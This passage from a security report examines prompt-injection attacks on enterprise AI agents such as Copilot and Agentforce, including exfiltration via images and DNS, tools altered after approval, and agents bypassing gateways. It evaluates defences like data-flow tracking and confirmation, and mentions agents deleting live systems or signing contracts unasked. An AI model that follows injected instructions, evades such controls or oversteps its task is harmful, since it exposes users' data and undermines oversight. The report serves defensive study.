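| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions after adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the model, or labels on outside text | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
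| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

The rows cover different replications, so they don't rank the defences precisely. The loss of protection against adapted attacks is more informative. Many checks on tools recognised an action by its form, and the adapted attack achieved the same thing in another form. For example, one check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed balances sent in an attachment.

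Confirmation prevented all harm in these runs, but the simulated user approved only actions specified in the task. A person who has to approve dozens of steps a day will be less careful. BodySnatcher also showed that confirmation fails when the platform sends the request to the wrong person.

Confirmation can also prevent useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished the user's task in 26% of sessions with confirmation (7 of 27), 40% without a defence, and 67% with data-flow tracking (18 of 27). The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence, so the loss may come from how GPT-5.6-luna handles a request to wait. The comparison is rough for every model because the sessions with and without confirmation had different mixes of tasks.

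One result concerns tools that change after a user has approved them, as postmark-mcp did. When approval was tied to the tool's name, 15 of 16 sessions ended in harm. None of 16 did when the software approved a hash of the tool's description, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and checked it at every call. This protects against an altered description, but the developer of postmark-mcp altered the code. If a tool runs on its developer's server, the description and its hash can stay the same while the tool begins to copy every email.

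### Why ReLeak worked when EchoLeak did not reproduce

Twelve of the replications rebuild published injection attacks on shipped products, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. These replications caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions in the main runs. No model reproduced EchoLeak, even in the later rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called EchoLeak's requests an attack and refused them. Yet in the summer of 2026, Cato's researchers used new injected emails to make Microsoft's shipped Copilot send out confidential data in three ways.

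The count is low partly because the injected text never reached the model in some sessions. It reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions that have a log. If the same share holds for all 180 sessions, harm still occurred in only about 2% of those in which the text reached the model, so current models do seem to resist these particular attacks.

Cato, however, had AI agents write new attacks and try them on Copilot instead of replaying a published one. Punto Informatico reports that Copilot did not follow direct instructions but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Copilot might therefore have passed a test made of blunt, familiar attacks during the same weeks that Cato was getting data out of it.

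The replications estimate how often a fixed text succeeds across several models, while Cato looked for any text that would work on one product and could discard the failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives no count of those failures. An attacker can also keep trying until a text works, and that text can then be very reliable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail, which researchers reported succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

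Familiarity may help the models resist old attacks, since developers can train on published examples. Wang and colleagues checked whether models had memorised the incidents by showing three models the opening of each replication. The models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108, which makes memorisation less likely. The check doesn't test whether training had taught the models to recognise similar wording.

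Missing product details explain another part of the gap. Four of the injection attacks work only if the product automatically loads images in the agent's answers, which the public reports had not made clear enough for the first rebuild. After the researchers restored such details, ForcedLeak reproduced. The researchers reran eight of the twelve attacks in these later rounds. Five reproduced on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between none and four reproduced on each of the five current models. On GPT-4.1-mini, AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow reproduced in at least half of the sessions.

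A missing image display can't explain a refusal, though. In EchoLeak, as Reddy and Gujral describe it, the model has to write the image address before the application can load anything, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused at that earlier step. The choice of model and the wording of the email are likelier explanations for the refusal.

The replications also all use one simple agent program, in which the model gives one action per turn and a simulated service answers. Copilot has its own search, instructions and filters, none of which the study tested. The researchers also ran ten replications of destructive actions in two shipped coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, with much the same results as in their own program. In one replication, the agent copies placeholders for files stored in the cloud and then deletes the originals, and both products lost files in all three sessions. These runs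 give some reassurance that the results on accidents hold for shipped coding agents. The researchers ran no injection attacks in a shipped product, so the runs are not evidence about Copilot or Agentforce.

Adaptation is the best-supported explanation for the difference, because in Cato's tests direct instructions failed but disguised ones worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had found the same pattern in published defences. Wang and colleagues suggest that vendors rerun the replications before each release, at a cost of $0.54 to $47 per model. This is a sensible test for accidents, such as those involving a shared database, because no attacker is rewording the input to get past the model. For prompt injection, vendors would also have to write new attacks against the finished product, as Cato did, and publish how many failed.

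## Access controls that limit the damage

An attacker who keeps rewording an email may eventually find a version that the model follows. The company's losses then depend on controls outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. The model may request any action, but a separate component, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before anything happens. For example, a spending cap in the payment system still applies if the model fails to follow an instruction in its prompt to keep payments small.

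A reference monitor can stop only the actions that pass through it. Kodathala tested a gateway of this kind with two agent programs that still had their own shell, file and web tools. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. The monitor also enforces the policy as written, which may not be what the user meant.

### Permissions for the user, the agent and the task

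An assistant should be able to do only what the user may do, what the company has approved the agent to do, and what the current task needs. The rights in force are then the overlap of three sets:

R = U ∩ A ∩ T,

where U stands for the user's permissions, A for the agent's and T for the task's.

Suppose a purchasing manager has 40,000 emails in her mailbox and can open 200,000 company files. Her company has approved an agent that reads mail and drafts replies. She asks it to summarise the 25 emails suppliers sent this week. The overlap is permission to read those 25 emails. The files are outside A because the agent is approved only for mail, and the other 39,975 emails are outside T because the task doesn't require them.

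Products often enforce fewer limits than this. For the Copilot Studio agent that reached Salesforce through an administrator account, R was equal to A, so every user could open whatever that account could open. Delegated access restores the limit of the user's own permissions, U, and a company can narrow A by removing tools from the agent. If T is not enforced as well, an attacker who plants instructions in an email can still reach everything that both the user and the agent may open.

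A task limit can also stop an agent from overstepping when nobody has attacked it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within its payment limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The guide recommends giving each task its own token, tied to the user who started it, and exchanging that token for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one kind of action.

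It is difficult to work out which permissions a task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". In GitLab, a service for managing code, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while the model's input may already contain a stranger's text. Restarting with an empty input is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned. An administrator can write the limits in advance for repeated jobs such as processing invoices. For open-ended requests, a program has to infer the limits, and an attacker may be able to influence the inference.

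Customer-facing agents have no employee login to supply U. For these agents, Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers to use the customer's verified identity to limit all the data an action can reach. If a developer checks the identity but then queries the whole customer table, the verification protects very little.

Some evidence suggests that these limits work. Kodathala's gateway checks a signature on each user message, then the user's role, the tool and details such as the recipient. On a banking benchmark, it blocked all seven hostile tool calls that the tested agents made, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. When outside text was marked as untrusted but the gateway was not used, two attacks succeeded. Kodathala also applied the gateway to nine incidents from the OpenClaw study by Shapira and colleagues. The gateway blocked all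 nine, while a policy that checked only the details of each call blocked four. Both tests were small and were run by the gateway's developer. The identity check does not stop an injection that acts with the real user's authority, so only the rules about tools and recipients help against one.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials out of an agent's reach altogether, which also guards against accidents such as the Replit deletion.

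### What the assistant can search

A company can also leave sites or folders out of the index that the assistant searches. A payroll file that isn't in the index can't enter the model's input through a search, whether an attacker planted the question or an employee asked it innocently.

This matters most for products that search everything the user has permission to open, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. After SearchLeak, eSecurity Planet advised companies to review permissions in SharePoint, OneDrive, Exchange and Teams, but did not measure how much data narrower access would have protected.

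Excluding files from the index leaves the assistant with less information, and its answers may not mention the gap. If the manager asks whether an offer fits the budget and the budget is outside the index, she may get an answer based on an old email that mentions a different figure. A company can exclude a payroll site that few people need, but it can hardly exclude the inbox from an assistant that summarises email. Removing a file from the index also doesn't change who may open it, so an agent with a tool that reads files directly might still reach it.

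### An account for each agent

OpenAI's guide recommends giving agents identities separate from those of employees. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID does this by giving agents entries in the directory where a company already manages its employees' accounts.

An agent that uses an employee's login has all of that employee's permissions. Giving the agent its own identity lets the company set its permissions separately and disable it without locking the employee out. If the log records both identities, an investigator can also distinguish what the employee did from what the agent did for her.

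Disabling the account may not end an incident. OpenAI points out that stopping a task does not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that work already under way can continue after a credential is cancelled. Responders therefore need to be able to both stop tasks and cancel credentials.

Giving an agent its own account does not by itself limit what the agent can do, however. Drift had its own connection account in its customers' Salesforce systems, which helped investigators search the logs but did not prevent the theft. If the agent's account has broad rights and the product does not also check the user's rights, the company still has the service-identity problem, though with better records. OpenAI offers no measurements for this recommendation. A separate account is fairly clearly useful for investigations, but it probably prevents few losses on its own.

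### Removing one part of the trifecta

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

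Property C is broader than an exit channel because it includes deleting or altering records, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real mailbox. Without C, it can send messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it may research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

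The rule is useful at the design stage because a company can apply it without estimating how often a model resists injection. But many of the tasks people want an email assistant to do require all three properties. Evoke Security (2025) objects that an assistant with A and B depends on human approval, which moves the burden to the user. Meta concedes that approval works badly for agents that run in the background.

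The claim that any two properties are safe together is also too strong. A copy of Meta's diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe", but Kiro deleted a live system with only B and C, and no hostile input. An agent with A and C but no private data could still send abusive messages from a company's address. In its text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection, and says it does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

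Companies may also misjudge which properties their agents have. In the ServiceNow attack, the hostile text came from an employee's ticket, which a designer might have counted as trusted input. Before ReLeak, a Copilot customer who had read Microsoft's documentation would have thought the code sandbox could not send data out. The rule's logic is sound for preventing data theft when a company classifies its agent's properties correctly, but these cases show how easily it can misclassify them. Meta gives no test results for the rule.

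### Confirmation before an action

A confirmation step pauses the agent for approval before it carries out an action. This can stop an email with injected instructions from making the agent send data, or prevent a mistake such as an accidental deletion. It does nothing about data the model has already read, and it can't stop leaks that involve no action to approve, such as data sent when an image loads automatically.

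Salesforce at first treated the PipeLeak email leak as a matter of how each customer had configured the agent, since customers could already require human approval, according to longform.social. After press coverage, the company told VentureBeat that confirmation was now on by default for email actions, according to Claw Times. The default matters because it would also protect customers who had never looked at the setting.

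The new default may not cover every action. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's assessment, warns that custom actions can still send email or call outside services without confirmation unless the operator turns confirmation on for each one. Both statements can be true if the default applies to Salesforce's own email actions but not to those that customers build. Administrators should check the confirmation setting on each custom action that can send email or data.

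People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. Suppose a manager receives 40 requests a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. She will see a hostile request about once every 250 working days. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of attention "confirmation fatigue". Confirmation prevented all harm in tests by Wang and colleagues, but they used a simulated user, which does not get tired.

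A company can make human approval more reliable by asking for it less often and showing the reviewer more about each action. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A reviewer has more reason to question "Send the contract draft to an address outside the company" than "Use Outlook." Amazon introduced peer review after the Kiro outage, which adds a second person who may catch problems the first no longer notices.

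Someone also has to decide which actions need approval, and that list can have gaps. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used a network-testing command the developers had wrongly exempted from approval.

### Restrictions on where data can go

An exit restriction checks a request's destination against a list or rule before the request leaves. It can be in the browser (like Copilot's domain list), in the vendor's platform, or on the company's network.

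Salesforce's version for Agentforce is called Trusted URLs. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that the platform blocks agent-generated links to domains the customer has not approved. Administrators therefore had to list every outside service their agents mention, including feedback forms and knowledge bases, or risk breaking the agents.

The list did not block every way of taking data out. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports on SalesBleed, a set of flaws that let attackers take customer data out through the domain name system (DNS). A computer uses DNS to find the server behind a web address. The name it looks up can carry data, even if the computer never opens the page. Salesforce fixed the flaws in August 2026. The attack on Claude Code also used DNS, so a company that tests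 only whether an agent can load an unapproved page will miss this kind of leak.

A stricter arrangement removes the agent's direct network access. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* (2026) describes an open-source proxy that sits between an agent and the internet. The agent holds the passwords but can reach the internet only through the proxy, which holds none. The proxy scans every request, limits how much data may go to each domain and blocks anything it cannot read. The proxy's developer, Joshua Waldrep, contrasts this with tools that the agent has to call itself, which a manipulated agent can skip.

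The proxy blocks legitimate requests that time out or use a format it can't scan, which interrupts work. The scanner looks for 48 kinds of credential, so it would probably recognise an API key but not a paragraph about contract prices. The separation depends on the company setting up its network correctly, and Help Net Security describes the design but doesn't report a test of how much it stops. A company can put such a proxy around OpenClaw or a coding agent on its own machines, but not around Copilot, where the request to the attacker may come from Microsoft's servers.

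### Approval tied to a tool's content

Approving tools by name did not protect users when postmark-mcp turned malicious. The alternative is to approve a hash of the tool's exact description or code, check it before each use, and block the tool after any change until someone approves it again. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this check stopped every altered description.

Christodorescu and colleagues point to a similar check in web browsers, called Subresource Integrity. A website's developer records the hash of a script from another company, and the browser refuses to run the script if it has changed.

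OpenAI recommends that companies review important changes to connectors before allowing them. For example, an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and the company should block the new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it.

Each update takes time to check, and a reviewer who sees fifty small changes a month may approve them as automatically as any other prompt. The hash may miss changes to tools that run on someone else's server, so the company has to rely on limiting what data those tools receive.

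### How data-flow tracking works

The controls above mostly check one action at a time. Data-flow tracking also records where each piece of data came from, so the system can apply different rules to an address the manager typed and one that appeared in a stranger's email.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarize this week's supplier emails and send the summary to her director.

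1. A "privileged" model reads only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the director.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable, and the privileged model never reads them.
3. The interpreter passes the emails to a "quarantined" model, which writes the summary. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can change the summary but can't add a step to the program.
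4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The summary inherits the tags of the emails behind it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The tags are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the program. If the manager had asked the assistant to send an order to the address given in a supplier's email, the program would be correct, but a hostile email could supply the address. The tag would show that the address came from an untrusted source, and a policy requiring a trusted recipient would block the call. The policy would also block a genuine supplier's address unless someone confirmed it.

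FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa and colleagues, uses similar tags, but its main model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first, so it can respond to what it finds. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Alice, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

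FIDES then applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if it based the decision on trusted data. It may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

With these rules alone, an ordinary agent would become almost useless after reading its first outside email, because all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts the email in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the agent needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model can answer yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it.

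### What tracking achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The injection counts below exclude cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
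| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks but made the agent less useful, and hiding text in variables recovered some of that loss. Microsoft's researchers emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent has the same policy checks. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an ordinary agent without the checks. On that comparison, the simple average of task completion across the four settings falls from about 84% to 50%.

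Some of those failures are intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures happen because GPT-4o confuses variable names or calls the wrong tool. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so better models should recover part of the loss.

The zero result also needs caution, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could enter. A company has to label its own data without knowing where an attack will come from. But if the labels are right, an attacker can't get past the policy by rewording the email, as they might with any filter, because the policy doesn't depend on the wording.

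FIDES also doesn't count information that leaks through the order or choice of actions, as when a model picks between two indexed web addresses.

Independent tests of CaMeL suggest that its protection depends heavily on the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it against attacks that pass off false data as genuine instead of giving the model instructions. Without a defence, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL's two models but no policies, 25.0% still succeeded, because the quarantined model extracted wrong values. Adding normal policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%. A strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the choice of steps, reduced it to zero, but complete policies are much harder to write for real companies, according to the study.

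*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for each defence, reports more favourable results. At most 6.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence built around the agent. Agents using either defence completed 26% to 67% of their tasks, depending on the model.

CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing agent. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one comparison because CaMeL needs its own interpreter and policies written for each benchmark, and the researchers could not fit it into their common test program without replacing the core of the defence. A vendor would have more work to do, since it would need policies for every tool its customers connect.

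CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any of it runs. For example, a company may forbid disconnecting a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT examines the possible paths through the program and, if one breaks the rule, sends the privileged model the path that needs repair. This saves work and prevents half-finished changes. It also rejects some safe programs, because it simplifies loops to check them. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on benchmark and security-team tasks. None of the results for these designs come from a shipped enterprise assistant.

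### Tested controls and recommended ones

| Control | Evidence that it changes the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Limits by user, tool and recipient | Blocked hostile calls in Kodathala's small tests |
| Confirmation | Prevented harm in simulations, but with an ideal reviewer |
| Approval tied to content | Stopped altered tool descriptions in simulations |
| Data-flow tracking | Stopped most or all attacks in several benchmarks, at a large cost in completed tasks |
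| Exit restrictions | Blocked known routes in real products, where researchers then found others |
| Smaller search index | Recommended, with no measured effect on attacks |
| Separate agent identity | Recommended, mainly useful for investigation and shutdown |
| Rule of Two | Recommended, supported by argument and past attacks |

An untested control may be no weaker than a tested one. A search almost certainly can't return a file that isn't in the index, while a benchmark result may not carry over to a real office. Evidence is missing on how often companies configure these controls correctly and keep them that way.

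### One hostile email under four set-ups

In the earlier example, the manager asks for a summary of 25 supplier emails for her director. One email is from an attacker and contains instructions to find confidential price negotiations and send them to an outside address. We assume that the filter misses this email and that any model that reads it follows the instructions. The outcomes below follow from each set-up's design and are not test results.

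| Set-up | What the attacker can get | What the company gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full mailbox, open exits | Anything in 40,000 emails | Nothing |
| Access to this week's supplier emails, open exits | Anything in 25 emails | Answers that need other messages |
| Full mailbox, confirmation before sending | Nothing if she refuses, anything in 40,000 emails if she approves | Her time and attention |
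| Data-flow tracking with correct labels and policies | No emails, but influence over the summary | Tasks in which an outsider's text has to decide the next step |

In the first set-up, the assistant searches the mailbox, finds the negotiations and sends them. The manager may still get a normal summary.

With narrow access, the same instruction can expose nothing older than a week. The loss is much smaller, but the attacker can still take the other suppliers' emails, which may contain current prices that a competing supplier might want. The manager also can no longer use the same session to compare this week's offers with last year's.

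Outcomes vary most when the user has to confirm the email. If the screen shows an unfamiliar address and the text of the negotiations, she will probably refuse. If it says only that the assistant wants to send an email, she may approve, because she asked for one. Confirming emails also doesn't stop data from leaving through an image that loads with the answer, because she isn't asked to approve the image.

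Under data-flow tracking, the program contains one message, to the director, whose address counts as trusted because it comes from the company directory. The email cannot add a second message or a search, but it can still change what the quarantined model writes. Costa and colleagues mention an email that produces an empty summary, and a more careful attacker could make the summary omit a competitor's lower price or report that a supplier's bank account has changed. A policy could block any text based on untrusted email, but that would block the summary too. If the director pays an invoice because of that summary, the company loses money even though no data has leaked, so someone still has to check new bank details with the supplier.

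## Who finds, fixes and answers for the flaws

A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can limit what the assistant reads, but only Microsoft can fix flaws in it, and Microsoft has often learned of them from outsiders. Aim Labs, Varonis, Capsule and Cato each reported their attacks privately and held back the details until Microsoft had changed its service. OpenClaw's maintainers also write the fixes for their product, but each owner must install them.

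The time a customer stays exposed after a researcher reports a flaw is therefore a sum:

exposure = time until a fix exists + time until it is in place.

The second term is usually small for a hosted product, but Microsoft's fix for the confidential-email fault had not reached every customer 16 days after the company's notice.

### Months to repair a hosted product

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*) that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems around the flaw in May, and took five months in all, which he called very long for this kind of report. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the flaw to them.

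Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025, according to BeyondMachines, and Windows Central (2026) also reports that Microsoft had patched it by 13 January. The ShareLeak dates below come from Claw Times and the CoSnitch dates from United Nations University, so both are second-hand. Infosecurity Magazine takes the ReLeak fix dates from Cato's own timeline, and Punto Informatico gives the period in which Cato reported the three flaws.

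| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |
| Reprompt (consumer Copilot) | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 |
| ShareLeak | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 |
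| ReLeak, generated document | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak, image through Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 |

The ranges cover every interval that the known dates allow. The figure for ShareLeak assumes that the disputed January patch worked.

Many security researchers give a vendor 90 days before they publish. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak and ReLeak's sandbox flaw within that time, but took longer to fix Reprompt and CoSnitch. It met the deadline for EchoLeak only if Aim reported the flaw at the very end of January and Microsoft finished the fix at the very start of May. The other two ReLeak repairs may or may not have met it. Infosecurity Magazine describes Microsoft's response to ReLeak as prompt, which is fair for the sandbox flaw but too generous for the other two.

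Companies have repaired more familiar faults much faster. ServiceNow dealt with BodySnatcher within a week, and Paradox.ai and McKinsey closed their open interfaces within about a day. Engineers know how to fix an interface that doesn't check logins. Protecting Copilot from a hostile email is harder, because Microsoft has to block the attack without breaking ordinary requests. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw, the most conventional of the ReLeak three, well before the others, which fits this explanation. But these few cases come from different companies and don't show whether Microsoft is getting faster.

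### What customers could do while they waited

Customers had no public warning of any of these flaws before Microsoft fixed them, so they could only take general precautions. Aim Labs knew of no setting that would have helped against EchoLeak. A company with an agent exposed to ShareLeak could have removed the agent's email tool or required approval before the agent sent anything, but only if someone had realised that a form could carry instructions. Employers could have guarded against Reprompt and CoSnitch by telling staff not to connect work accounts to the consumer Copilot.

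After repairing a flaw, Microsoft normally tells customers they don't need to do anything. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, its advisory on a different Copilot flaw from 2026, lists customer action as "Not required." That is correct about the repair, but customers may still want to know whether anyone used the flaw before it was fixed.

SearchLeak at least left signs that administrators could look for. The Next Web reports that Varonis advised watching for Copilot search links with HTML or encoded text in the question, and for unusual requests to Bing's image service. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, from Thailand's national computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), gives administrators the same advice. The links are probably the better clue, because employees' browsers often contact Bing for harmless reasons. A company could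 also search old mail for such links if it kept records from before the fix.

Public records of a flaw can lag behind its repair. The ShareLeak entry appeared in MITRE's database on 22 January 2026, a week after the patch. Two of the three ReLeak entries were still empty weeks after the repair, so a security team relying on the database alone would not yet have known what those flaws were.

### The second wait for OpenClaw's owners

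OpenClaw's maintainers fixed CVE-2026-25253, which let a malicious web page take control of the gateway, before the flaw was disclosed. They release a new version about every two days. If fixes come out at random times, an owner who updates once a month waits an average of 15 days to install one. If the maintainers take a week to write the fix, that owner is exposed for about 22 days on average, which is less time than Copilot's customers were exposed to any flaw in the table.

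But the danger during those 15 days is greater. OpenClaw's code is public, so an attacker can compare the new version with the old one and see what the maintainers fixed while many owners are still running the old version. When Varonis and Cato published their methods, no customer was still running a vulnerable version of Copilot. The release rate also shows only how often owners could have updated. An owner who has forgotten about an installation stays exposed indefinitely, because the maintainers can't update it for them. ServiceNow's self-hosted customers likewise stayed exposed to BodySnatcher until they installed the fix.

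Central control also lets the vendor change a product without any action by the customer. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, notes that a model update can change how an agent behaves without leaving the record that a company's change procedures expect. A company that tests Copilot in June might be using a different product by October. The small web pages that Rehberger noticed in Copilot in autumn 2025 were one such change, and they gave him a new way to get data out.

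### How one flaw was medium, high and critical

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "critical", its highest rating, according to Varonis. Microsoft also gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, which counts as high.

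The gap between the two scores comes from a single entry in the formula. CVSS adds a number for the damage to a number for how easily an attacker can cause it, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. A serious loss of confidentiality, with no effect on anything else, gives a damage value of 3.60. For a flaw that an outsider can exploit over the internet without a login or special conditions, the other value is

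8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U,

where U is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. With a click required, the total is 3.60 + 2.84, which rounds up to 6.5. Without one, it is 3.60 + 3.89, which rounds up to 7.5.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record, which lists user interaction as required. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026), from another vulnerability database, has the same values except that it lists no interaction, which raises the severity score to 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) says the NVD also assumed no interaction. The Next Web disputes this and says the NVD's entry showed 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score. The NVD can display a vendor's score beside its own and can revise an entry, so the two outlets may have seen different scores. Microsoft's score fits the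 attack better because the victim had to click a link.

Microsoft assigns the "critical" label on a separate scale, using its own judgement. It can consider factors the basic CVSS formula ignores, such as how many companies use the product. A customer who saw only the 6.5 might therefore have treated SearchLeak as much less urgent than one who saw only the label.

Microsoft does not always give the lower score, since it rated EchoLeak higher than the NVD did. Writers can also describe the same score differently. United Nations University calls CoSnitch's 8.8 "critical", while TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* calls it "high", the correct term on the CVSS scale.

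An OpenClaw owner can use a severity score to decide how soon to update. Copilot's customers have nothing to install, so the score matters to them mainly if it affects whether they hear about the flaw.

### Files read without a log entry

Zack Korman, who worked at the security company Pistachio, found a fault in the audit log that companies use to see which files employees and assistants have opened. When Microsoft's Copilot summarised a file without linking to it, the log could fail to record that Copilot had used the file. Korman reported the fault on 4 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 44 days later, on 17 August.

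Microsoft rated the fault "important" rather than "critical", so it did not issue a CVE number. It told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had described the same behaviour a year earlier.

The fault didn't give employees access to anything new, which may explain the rating. But suppose a sales manager used Copilot to go through the client list in the week before she joined a competitor. Her employer might later have searched the log, found no entry for the file and concluded that she hadn't used it. The repair makes later entries reliable but doesn't show which earlier ones are missing. Microsoft's silence therefore did harm that the repair could not undo, because customers who don't know about the fault have no reason to doubt the log for that period.

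### When the vendor calls it configuration

Salesforce accepted that PipeLeak involved prompt injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", according to longform.social. Capsule rejected that description and did not accept optional human approval as the solution.

Salesforce had a point, because customers who had turned on approval would have had a chance to stop the email. But approval was off by default, and few administrators would have guessed that someone could give an agent orders through an enquiry form on their website. Salesforce later made confirmation the default for email actions, in effect accepting that the default setting was its responsibility.

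Under Salesforce's guidance, administrators are responsible for governing the data an agent uses and for defining its topics and actions carefully. PipeLeak only partly fits that division of responsibility, because the customer chose to let the agent send email but could not control whether the model would follow instructions in a stranger's text.

A fairer way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the loss with what they knew at the time. Only Microsoft could have prevented EchoLeak. The developer who connected a Copilot Studio agent to Salesforce through an administrator's account could have chosen an account with less access, so the customer was mostly responsible. Responsibility for PipeLeak was shared, but more of it was Salesforce's, because Salesforce knew more about the danger and controlled the default setting.

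A vendor that accepts a flaw as its own usually fixes the product for everyone, but if it calls the problem a configuration issue, each customer has to find and fix it separately.

Iyer cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, even though the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The ruling suggests that a company will struggle to pass the blame to its own software. It is only a rough guide to who would pay after a failure like EchoLeak, because the case concerned wrong advice rather than leaked data and the tribunal handles small claims.

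### Owners, inventories and defaults

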